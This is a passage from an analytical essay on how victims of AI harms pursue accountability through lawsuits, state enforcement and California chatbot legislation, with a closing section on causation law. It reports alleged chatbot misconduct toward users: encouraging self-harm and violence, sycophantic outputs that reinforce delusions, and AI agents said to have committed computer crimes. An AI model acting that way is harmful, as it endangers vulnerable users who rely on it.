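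The plaintiffs all allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a verdict could come years after the model was withdrawn. The verdict could still affect later models if the jury faulted a practice that OpenAI still followed, such as how much it tests models before release.

Adults are more prominent in these lawsuits than in the state chatbot bills, which mostly concern children. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers' description of eight of the cases, five of which involve deaths, at ages 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Jain estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organization since May 2024 about harms they blame on chatbots, and that roughly 80 percent of them are men. A court has to hear an adult's claim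 even if no legislator finds him sympathetic, so lawsuits can partly make up for the narrowing of the movement's agenda.

Other developers face claims too. NPR reviewed legal records and reported in September that it had found at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged chatbot harms. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. The lawsuits are accusations, and their number depends on who found a lawyer, so the count is no better than the Human Line Project's files as a measure of how common the harm is.

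### From private complaints to state lawsuits

Families can help public enforcers long before their own cases reach trial. The best evidence is often a chat log on the user's phone, which the family can quote in a public complaint. A state's lawyers can then compare the conversation with the company's promises about safety, interview the family and use the state's powers to demand records. Families have more difficulty sharing company documents, because judges often order the parties to keep them confidential. Public authorities can also help families, as when a police examination of Juliana's phone showed the Montoyas what chatbots had written to her.

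A lawsuit can also give a plaintiff access to chatbot conversations she wasn't part of. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The following week, a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Such orders matter because companies may otherwise withhold the logs. Garcia had testified that Character.AI kept her own son's last words from her as trade secrets.

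The timing suggests that attorneys general have been paying attention to the seven lawsuits against OpenAI. In December 2025, a month after those lawsuits, 42 attorneys general sent chatbot developers a letter demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed its own lawsuit.

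The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their case is in one respect easier than the Raines', because a bereaved family has to show that a chatbot helped cause a particular death, while a state suing over deceptive claims can focus on what the company told the public and what it knew. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and their complaints cover bad tax advice and AI agents that allegedly committed computer crimes. No family group had campaigned on most of these subjects.

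The states' eight lawsuits are weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would be. The states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states also relied on whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions, not only on families. OpenAI has called the situations in the families' lawsuits "incredibly heartbreaking" and says it keeps improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress and directs people to help. A settlement like Meta's could mean that no court ever rules on the states' allegations.

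### What the companies changed

Character.AI tightened its rules several times after Garcia sued. It first introduced a separate model for users under 18, with less sensitive or suggestive content, and a notice after an hour on the platform. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors by November 25. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter. Garcia's lawsuit had prompted many of those reports, and she had testified to the Senate six weeks earlier. She very probably helped bring about the change, although senators had also just proposed a ban on AI companions for minors.

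The change went further than any court had ordered, and it came before the settlement. Its effect depends on whether Character.AI can tell who is under 18. In March 2026, parents were still lobbying Congress for a law requiring companies to find ways to identify minors who lie about their age.

OpenAI also acted quickly. On the day the Raines sued, it published a plan for handling users in crisis and acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. On September 29, 2025, it introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of possible self-harm. The lawsuit probably at least hastened these controls, given how soon they followed.

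The parental controls only work if the teenager accepts the link, and the teenager can later remove it, although the parent then gets a notice. A teenager can also open another account without the parent knowing. The controls will therefore work best when the parent already knows about the risk and the teenager cooperates. They would not have helped Brooks, who was in his late forties.

Changes to the models themselves could protect adults too. In a test reported by 404 Media, researchers posed as a user with signs of delusion and talked to five models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. The safer models became more cautious as the conversations got longer, the opposite of the weakness OpenAI had described. Real users may behave differently from researchers, and the companies have since released newer models.

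The test shows that a developer can make this kind of conversation safer, but not how much of the improvement is due to victims. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix a chatbot that embarrasses them. The victims' influence is clearest for the limits on teenagers, because the companies acted soon after lawsuits about teenagers and referred to outside concern.

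### Deepfake survivors and the Take It Down Act

People whose classmates or acquaintances used AI to make fake nude images of them have won a federal law. In October 2023, a boy at a Texas high school made such images of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and her friends from ordinary photographs and spread them on Snapchat. Berry and her mother spent months trying to get the images removed, but Snapchat acted only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Francesca Mani, a 14-year-old student in New Jersey, began campaigning after a similar incident at her school.

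Berry and Mani lobbied for the Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

Berry's contribution is unusually easy to see, because the 48-hour rule addresses the delay she experienced and the senator who helped her wrote the bill. But she and Mani had advantages that most AI victims lack. Nobody doubted that they had been wronged, and the remedy was simple. The first lady campaigned for the bill, and large technology companies, including Meta and Snap, supported it.

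Prosecutors could use the act's criminal provisions immediately, and in April 2026 they announced a first conviction, of an Ohio man. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can now seek penalties from platforms that ignore valid removal requests. A survivor can report a platform to the commission but cannot sue the platform under the act, so she depends on officials to pursue her complaint.

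The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, founded by a survivor of nonconsensual pornography, welcomed the criminal provisions but opposed the removal rule. It warned that people could abuse the rule to remove lawful material and that the commission might enforce it selectively. Trump gave critics some reason to worry when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself too. The group's objection shows that organized survivors can criticize a popular remedy, even one that other survivors fought for.

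The act does little to control AI developers. It punishes people who publish the images and places duties on platforms that host them, but it does not require developers of image generators to stop users from making them. That gap became obvious in January 2026, when users of X, Elon Musk's social network, used its Grok chatbot to undress women and children in photographs. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature after regulators in several countries objected. The act's removal rule took effect four months later.

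## How do AI companies respond when advocates seek new laws?

Within about a year, OpenAI lobbied against a California bill on children's chatbots, proposed its own ballot measure, partnered with a charity that had backed the bill, and endorsed a law named after a teenager whose parents are suing the company. That law requires much more of AI developers than OpenAI's first proposal did. But in the final weeks before passing it, legislators removed some of the provisions that would have helped outsiders check on the companies.

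### The weaker bill passes

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in September 2025. The bills defined the term by what a product can do, so they probably also cover some general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 required companies to tell users they were talking to AI if users might think otherwise, to respond to talk of suicide, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

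Early versions of SB 243 also required independent audits. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, later reminded lawmakers that they had dropped the audits after hearing from the industry about the cost and the risk to confidential information. Its letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Other amendments to SB 243 exempted some video game characters and smart speakers.

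Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, withdrew their support for SB 243 just before the final vote. So did Mothers Against Media Addiction, according to Mithani (2025), in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*. The Computer and Communications Industry Association had opposed the bill but came to support it, saying the amended version would protect children without "an overbroad ban on AI products", as CalMatters reported.

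AB 1064 had also been narrowed from its original version, which would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children and made developers classify their systems by risk, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) reports that more than 150 families who had lost children to harms from social media and AI had called for safer chatbots. Trade groups responded with digital ads, opinion pieces and letters arguing that the bill would restrict educational tools.

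On October 13, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he said might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

The prediction behind Newsom's objection was reasonable. No developer can easily show that a general-purpose chatbot is incapable of a harmful reply, and a cautious company might have excluded minors altogether. Common Sense Media would not have minded that result for companion chatbots, which it considers unsafe for anyone under 18. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether children should have these products at all than about what the bill would do.

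The industry also benefited from having a weaker bill to support. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had backed each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. But *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that two trade groups embraced SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064. Newsom could then reject the stricter bill and still say he had acted to protect children.

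### Rival ballot measures become one

California's voters can pass laws directly, so Common Sense Media filed its proposals as a ballot measure that fall. In December OpenAI filed a competing measure, largely copied from SB 243. Under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail. A voter who wanted to protect children might have supported both without realizing that OpenAI's measure added little to existing law.

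On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI accepted requirements that SB 243 lacked, including estimates of users' ages, yearly risk assessments and independent audits. The measure would also have banned advertising aimed at children and stopped chatbots from simulating romance with them. Common Sense Media dropped its proposals to ban smartphones in schools and to bar minors from using chatbots capable of erotic conversation, CalMatters reported.

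Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure itself and wanted to avoid confusing voters with two measures. Its founder, Jim Steyer, promised to pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot", and cited polls showing that Californians of every party wanted stronger protections. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED that the charity had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for "the societal license to be able to operate".

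Lehane's explanation is unusually frank. OpenAI could pay for advertisements and signature gatherers, but it could not make parents trust it. Common Sense Media could help OpenAI gain some of that trust because the charity was known for criticizing technology companies and had opposed OpenAI itself.

Other advocates objected that Steyer had negotiated alone. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a critical letter to lawmakers from CITED and Tech Oversight California, two groups that had worked on the state's technology laws. The groups warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and that its focus on "severe harms" left out emotional distress. John Bennett of CITED was also puzzled by the bargaining, because advocates usually start negotiations with the legislature from a very strong proposal.

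Bennett also worried that lawmakers would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters passed it. Padilla had raised a similar concern about early plans to put it in the state constitution. A compromise that suited the chatbots of 2026 could have been very hard to update when companies released different ones.

OpenAI's sponsorship of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition made matters worse because several people involved reportedly didn't know about it. A child-safety group can decide to support a company's proposal, but it can't make that decision properly if it thinks the proposal comes from other parents.

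In March a broader coalition sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let the company responsible for the harm write the rules. The coalition cited at least seven families' lawsuits against OpenAI and argued that a company with that record should not write the rules.

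OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign for a ballot measure, so it never went before voters. Common Sense Media then supported a bill in the legislature.

### How SB 1119 became Adam's Law

Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February 2026, and Assemblymembers Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks became its joint authors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill built on the ballot measure's framework, including its age checks, risk assessments and audits. It added a right for harmed children and their parents to sue.

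The threat of a ballot measure seems to have helped advocates. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a business coalition opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The coalition praised the bill for keeping the subject in the legislature, where businesses could take part in the discussion. Businesses could have had much less influence over a measure that voters had to accept or reject as written.

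Some advocates also wanted a stricter bill. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed the bill in April, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). By July, it and a group called Parent Collective were offering support if lawmakers added parts of a New York bill based on AB 1064. They wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children.

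They got part of this. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special relationship or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The June list of prohibited behavior included none of these. The law also replaced a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, which businesses had called subjective, with one on flattery "disproportionate to the context". A parent can judge from a chat log whether flattery is disproportionate, whereas the June wording depended on how a reply affected the child's use of the product and ability to make decisions.

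Other late changes favored the companies. An August version would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk to minors, and would have required every audit report to go to the attorney general. The digests on CalMatters Digital Democracy (2026) show that lawmakers removed the general duty. The attorney general can now request an audit report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Lawmakers also removed references to punitive damages.

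The June version of the bill would also have let people read incident reports that others had sent to a company. Families could then have compared cases, as the subpostmasters did, but without first having to find each other. The signed text requires only a way to submit reports.

Lawmakers last amended the legislation on August 28. The amendments narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. Politico also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak to Newsom about the legislation that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and no public evidence connects Altman's attempt to a particular change.

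OpenAI's letter of support, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), is dated the same day as the amendments. In it, OpenAI praises the bill for preserving teenagers' access to AI, including "responsible uses of memory", meaning a chatbot's use of earlier conversations. The June version of the bill required a parent's consent for this feature. The signed law still requires the feature to be off by default, but lets companies with effective safeguards provide it to users aged 16 and 17.

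In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the company argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. That may be true, since signs that a user is in danger can be clearer across several conversations than in one. But OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so memory could carry a harmful exchange into later ones.

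OpenAI also had commercial reasons to support the bill. On August 18 it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which already included many of the protections the bill required. Smaller competitors may find the rules harder to afford than OpenAI does. An association of startups complained that audits and risk assessments would cost its members disproportionately.

The Assembly passed the bill 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10. The legislature named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. His parents, Matthew and Maria, called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

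One provision addresses a problem that Megan Garcia described to the Senate. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. The law also preserves parents' right to request a child's data under California's privacy law. It will make it harder for a company to delete a conversation before a family can ask for it, though it doesn't guarantee that parents will see everything.

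### A useful bargain that others improved

The four texts differ most in what outsiders could find out and who could go to court.

| Text | Main duties | Independent audits | Who could sue | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 243, signed October 2025** | Disclose AI, respond to talk of suicide, remind known minors to take breaks | None | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
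| **AB 1064, vetoed October 2025** | Keep chatbots capable of specified harms away from minors | None | Attorney general, and harmed children or their guardians | Damages for the child |
| **Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, halted in 2026** | Estimate ages, assess risks, limit advertising and emotional manipulation | Yes, with risks reported to the attorney general | Attorney general | Financial penalties |
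| **SB 1119, signed September 2026** | Determine ages or protect everyone, assess risks before release, limit time and harmful replies | Yes, with reports available to the attorney general for cause | Certain public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | In the June version, up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |

Common Sense Media's conduct is only partly consistent with capture. It had a partnership with OpenAI, and the ballot deal left enforcement to the attorney general, whereas AB 1064, a bill the charity had sponsored, would have let families sue. That was a serious concession to a company facing lawsuits from bereaved parents. But the charity also got OpenAI to accept audits, which the industry had defeated months earlier, and it then supported SB 1119, which restored families' right to sue.

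The groups that refused the deal deserve much of the credit for that right. If they had all joined Common Sense Media, OpenAI might have faced little organized opposition to a measure that lawmakers would have struggled to amend. OpenAI won over the best-known child-safety charity in California, but that was not enough while other groups stayed independent, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have predicted.

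The holdouts don't deserve all the credit, however. Without the ballot campaign, the legislature might have had no agreed framework to improve, and businesses might have had less reason to prefer a bill. Newsom had also promised in his veto message to work on a new bill in 2026, and lawsuits and attorneys general were putting pressure on developers. Most plausibly, Common Sense Media struck a useful bargain, and it improved because other advocates could reject it.

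Bereaved families had little formal control over SB 1119. The organizations that supported it in July were mostly children's charities, technology policy groups and education authorities. The Raines gave the law its name and a powerful reason to pass it, but Steyer could negotiate over families' right to sue without asking bereaved parents. A victim-led group could have required a vote of its members before accepting a concession on that right, if it had the staff to follow the negotiations.

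The new right to sue is also limited. According to the authors' announcement, families can bring claims over crisis referrals, notices to parents, default protections and harmful replies. If a company skips a risk assessment or hires a poor auditor, a family will probably have to persuade a public prosecutor to act. The announcement also said that audit findings would go to the attorney general, but the digest of the signed law says they will go only on request. Victim groups could still help, because complaints from several families might give the attorney general reason to request a report.

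Adults gained little, although Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, had asked lawmakers to protect users of every age. Adults will receive the new protections only if a company applies them to everyone instead of determining users' ages, and most large developers will probably prefer to check ages.

### Who writes the bills in other states?

OpenAI's role in California at least became visible eventually. In September 2026, NPR reported that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country. Google had good reason to care about the wording of these laws, since it had settled with Garcia and other parents that January.

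A company can legitimately suggest the text of a bill, because legislators often need help from people who understand the product. Advocates write bills too. EPIC publishes a model chatbot bill, and Common Sense Media wrote an early version of its proposals for California lawmakers. The danger is that a bereaved parent may testify for a bill without knowing that a developer chose its definitions and exceptions.

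Those details can determine whom a law protects. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that many state chatbot laws protect minors only once a company knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. A company that never checks may avoid most of its duties. California instead requires companies to determine every user's age or protect everyone. Under proposed state rules, they could not rely only on the age a user gives.

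Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires companies to estimate users' ages, and it applies to any conversational AI service open to the public. The state's attorney general released draft rules in August. Eichen and Leong, lawyers who advise companies, welcomed signs that largely the same methods would satisfy both states. So even after a law passes, parents such as Cynthia Montoya, who took her daughter's story to Colorado's lawmakers, have another set of documents to read, while companies can pay lawyers to comment on them in detail.

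### Money for campaigns

Companies can also try to influence who writes the laws, or go around lawmakers. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on a successful ballot measure that exempted them from a California employment law. CalMatters contrasted that campaign with OpenAI's willingness to compromise. But the 2020 victory made OpenAI's first ballot measure a credible threat, because everyone in the negotiations knew a well-funded company could win.

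Victim groups cannot match such spending, but they can sometimes make it embarrassing, as parents tried to do with their projection on the National Gallery. This tactic works best when voters can see who is paying.

Donations to candidates are harder to judge. Before California's November 2026 election for governor, Gizmodo described both leading candidates as generally friendly to large technology companies. One of them, Xavier Becerra, had received significant donations from Silicon Valley and proposed modest limits on AI. As with companies' gifts to patient groups, the donors may have backed him because he already agreed with them.

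Newsom leaves office on January 7, 2027, six months before most duties under Adam's Law begin. OpenAI wrote to him that it looked forward to "continued study and collaboration throughout implementation", which it said would provide opportunities to improve key provisions. Airlines used the years after the Flight 3407 law passed in much the same way, and the victims' families noticed because they had kept a list of everything the regulator still had to do.

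## Does the model work when harm is spread out or uncertain?

The Flight 3407 families knew which crash had killed their relatives, and investigators had told them why. Many harms from AI are harder to see. A hiring tool may reject thousands of qualified people without any of them learning that software made the decision. A chatbot may slightly raise the risk of suicide among millions of users, some of whom would have died by suicide anyway.

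Diffuse harm and probabilistic harm pose separate difficulties, and a harm can be one without being the other. Diffuse harm falls on many people, each of whom may lose little or not notice. Probabilistic harm raises the risk across a population, and nobody can say for certain which cases the product caused.

### Many victims or an uncertain cause

The examples in this table come from the 43 disputes over AI that Pi and colleagues examined.

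| | Cause easy to trace | Cause uncertain in each case |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | Detroit police accused a pregnant woman of a crime after a faulty face recognition match | Families blame Character.AI's chatbots for harm to teenagers |
| **Many people** | An algorithm set British students' exam grades in 2020 | Job applicants say Workday's screening software discriminated against them |

The British students show that a large group of people can organize. They all knew that one formula had set their grades, and the government went back to their teachers' grades within days of their protests. Many different employers had turned down the job applicants, and Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. A court rejected this argument, but the case remains unresolved.

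Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, distinguishes uncertainty about whether a company or some background factor caused the harm from uncertainty about which of several companies caused it. A family whose son died after using three chatbots may face both. He might have died without using any of them, and the family must also work out which one mattered. Chat logs can help a lot with the second question but much less with the first.

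Suicides that families blame on chatbots may belong in the bottom right of the table. They look few because few families have sued, but a small increase in suicide risk across hundreds of millions of users would cause many more that nobody has connected to a chatbot.

### Noticing an injury

Before people can organize, they have to realize that something has hurt them. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps toward a dispute. In "naming", a person recognizes an experience as an injury. In "blaming", she holds someone else at fault for it. In "claiming", she asks that party for a remedy, and a dispute begins if they refuse or stall.

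"The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes: Naming, Blaming, Claiming" gives the example of shipyard workers who took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped thinking of this as normal. They then had to blame their employer or the insulation's manufacturer before they could make a claim.

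Felstiner and colleagues argue that most potential disputes end early because people don't notice the injury, don't think anyone is at fault, or complain only to friends. Courts and legislatures therefore see a small and unrepresentative share of injuries.

AI can interrupt this process at different points. A rejected applicant knows she didn't get the job but can't blame software she has never heard of. A man who believes a chatbot has helped him make a great discovery can't name the injury until the delusion weakens. Someone who has slowly replaced his friends with a chatbot may think the problem is his own shyness.

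Victim groups can publicize cases like that of Allan Brooks of the Human Line Project, which can help others recognize that they have been harmed and attribute the harm to someone. But before a group can publicize a case, someone has to connect the harm to an AI system.

Free lawyers would not solve the problem of victims not noticing an injury or not blaming anyone for it. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that making courts easier to use mainly helps people who have already done both, which could widen existing inequalities.

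Counting unnoticed injuries is also difficult, because asking workers about symptoms may make them notice the symptoms. But some injuries leave records. Felstiner and colleagues point out that researchers could find victims of unfair loans by reading the loan contracts. An auditor with a hiring tool's records could similarly look for applicants it had wrongly rejected, even if none had complained, but a victim group rarely has such records.

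### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but the government sent them letters demanding money, so they knew whom to blame. Starting in 2015, officials used an automated system to look for benefit overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and often spread it evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her yearly income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she was on benefits, and would calculate a debt she didn't owe.

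She could show the mistake with old payslips, if she still had them. Because the same method produced so many debts, a ruling on one person's debt could undermine the rest. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it settled a class action the following year. The judge who approved the settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

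Volunteers helped by running #NotMyDebt, a campaign that collected people's stories, while lawyers brought the court cases. The number of victims became an advantage once they could all point to the same error.

People can also know who is demanding money from them without knowing why. From 2013 to 2019, according to Pi and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered parents to repay childcare benefits, using an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Parents could not tell from the demands that their nationality had counted against them. An audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019, and the Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. The parents knew whom to blame, but they needed people with access to the system to show that it discriminated.

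### A 17 percent chance

Probabilistic harm is harder to deal with because even complete records may not show which cases the product caused. Researchers start with the relative risk (RR), the rate of an injury among people exposed to a product divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed.

Suppose that using a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 20 percent, an invented figure that means a relative risk (RR) of 1.2. If 1,000 users died by suicide, about 833 of them (1,000 ÷ 1.2) would have died without the chatbot, and about 167 deaths would be extra. If nothing distinguished one death from another, the chance that a particular death was one of the extra ones would be (RR − 1)/RR, or about 17 percent.

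A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, meaning a chance above 50 percent. By this formula, the relative risk would have to be greater than 2, so all 1,000 families could lose even though the chatbot had caused 167 of the deaths. The rule can also err the other way. With a relative risk of 2.5, the chance would be 60 percent, and all 1,000 families could win even though 400 of the deaths would have happened anyway.

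*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for US judges, says some courts treat a doubled risk as enough evidence to let a jury decide whether the exposure caused the injury. It warns that this reasoning needs a reliable study showing that the exposure can cause such an injury. Such a study of chatbots would be difficult, because lonely or depressed people may be more likely to confide in one. Their higher suicide rate could then make the chatbot look dangerous even if it had no effect.

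The formula also gives less information about an individual than it seems to. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says experts often mistake the share of extra cases for the probability that the exposure caused one person's illness, and that this error has entered legislation and court precedents. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, explains that the formula gives only a minimum for that probability. Suppose a chatbot caused someone to die in March who would otherwise have died in November. A count for the whole year would show no extra death, although the chatbot had caused one. The families in the example could therefore show a chance of at least 17 percent, and the true figure might be much higher.

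An average can also hide large differences between users. A 20 percent increase overall could mean that the chatbot multiplied the risk by five for one user in 20 and had no effect on anyone else. If all users otherwise faced the same risk, about 208 of the 1,000 deaths would occur in the vulnerable group, and 167 of those would be extra. The chance that the chatbot caused any given death in that group would be 80 percent. A family who could show that their son belonged to that group would have a strong case.

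Chat logs may help victim groups trace how a harm came about. An ordinary cancer patient's medical file doesn't record how radiation affected a cell, but a chat log can show that a chatbot discouraged a teenager from telling his parents about his plans. Case files collected by victim groups could also suggest what makes some users more vulnerable, though researchers would still have to compare those users with others who had similar conversations and came to no harm.

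### Paying for part of the damage

The law could also stop treating causation as all or nothing. *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (Rosenberg, 1984) proposed that manufacturers of toxic products pay for the proportion of injuries their products cause. In the chatbot example, if a court valued each death at $3 million, the developer would pay every family one-sixth of that, or $500,000. The total for 1,000 families would be $500 million, about the same as full damages for 167 deaths.

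Rosenberg also wanted courts to hear such claims as class actions, because proving each one separately costs so much that lawyers have little reason to take them. He suggested setting damages by a schedule and paying them from insurance funds. A group could then use one good study of the risk to seek payment for many people.

This would be unfair to individual families. The families of the 167 people whom the chatbot killed would get far too little, and the families of the other 833 would receive money for deaths it hadn't caused. But nobody could tell which families were which, and under the existing rule none of them would receive anything. In a later article, *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, Rosenberg argued that deterrence is the strongest reason for allowing claims based on risk, and perhaps the only one. For overseeing a developer, the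 total it pays matters more than how the money is divided.

Critics worried about where liability would stop. *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* describes a version of liability in which someone with a 1 percent chance of having been injured by a company would recover 1 percent of the damages. At that level, ordinary errors in a study could create liability for a harmless product. Gifford (2006) argues that scholars took the idea of compensating people without individual proof from workers' compensation, where statutes define who can claim and what they can get. Courts adopted the idea without those statutory limits.

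These objections are a good reason to set a minimum risk, but not to let a company ignore 167 deaths. The greater obstacle for AI victims is that proportional liability requires a trustworthy estimate of the relative risk, which a victim group can't calculate from its own members' cases.

### The downwinders

Fallout from the US government's nuclear tests in Nevada drifted over downwind towns in the 1950s and early 1960s, and some residents later developed cancer. Because people also get cancer without exposure to fallout, no medical test could show which cases the radiation had caused. Residents were soon seeking more than $2 billion, according to Stranaham, a journalist who wrote about the early claims.

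In *Allen v. United States* (1984), a federal judge in Utah had to decide whose injuries the nuclear tests had "more likely than not" caused. He also considered when the plaintiffs, as "laymen, not experts", should have known what fallout could do to them. That date matters because people can run out of time to sue before they connect an illness with its cause.

The trial judge ruled for the plaintiffs in fewer than half of 24 test cases, rejecting many of the claims because causation was uncertain. In 1987, an appeals court overturned the awards because the law protected the government from being sued over such policy decisions.

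The downwinders got further in Congress. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties during the tests and developed one of the listed cancers. They didn't have to prove that radiation had caused their cancer. The act lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payment to $100,000, and extended it to people in New Mexico, where the first nuclear test took place in 1945. The Tularosa Basin Downwinders Consortium had campaigned for the extension since New Mexico residents founded the group in 2005.

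*Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a more individual approach. Since 2005, South Korea has used compensation cases to calculate the probability that radiation caused a claimant's cancer. This gives the claimant's own exposure more weight than a fixed payment does, but it makes claiming harder and relies on the kind of calculation that Greenland criticized.

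The downwinders' campaign shows that victims can stay organized for decades and win money without proving that fallout caused each person's illness. It achieved much less as oversight, because the government had stopped testing bombs above ground in Nevada long before the first payments, so compensation could not change the conduct that had exposed them. A similar payment scheme for AI victims could also leave developers' conduct unchanged, particularly if taxpayers funded it.

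### The missing denominator

Estimating a risk requires counting both the injuries and the people exposed. Victim groups can collect reports of injuries, but AI developers usually hold the best data on how many people use a product and what happens in their conversations with it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

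The figure doesn't show how many of these people died, or whether ChatGPT made their deaths more or less likely. Measuring ChatGPT's effect would require comparing them with similar people who didn't use it. OpenAI has the conversations and health authorities have the death records, so someone would have to link the two while protecting users' privacy.

The comparison is essential because a product with so many users will have many users who die by suicide whether or not it is dangerous. If 9 in every 100,000 users died by suicide each year, which is close to the world average, there would be 72,000 such deaths among 800 million users even if ChatGPT had no effect. A 1 percent increase would add 720. No one could detect an increase that small from the cases that families discover, and the same cases might lead the public to imagine a much larger one.

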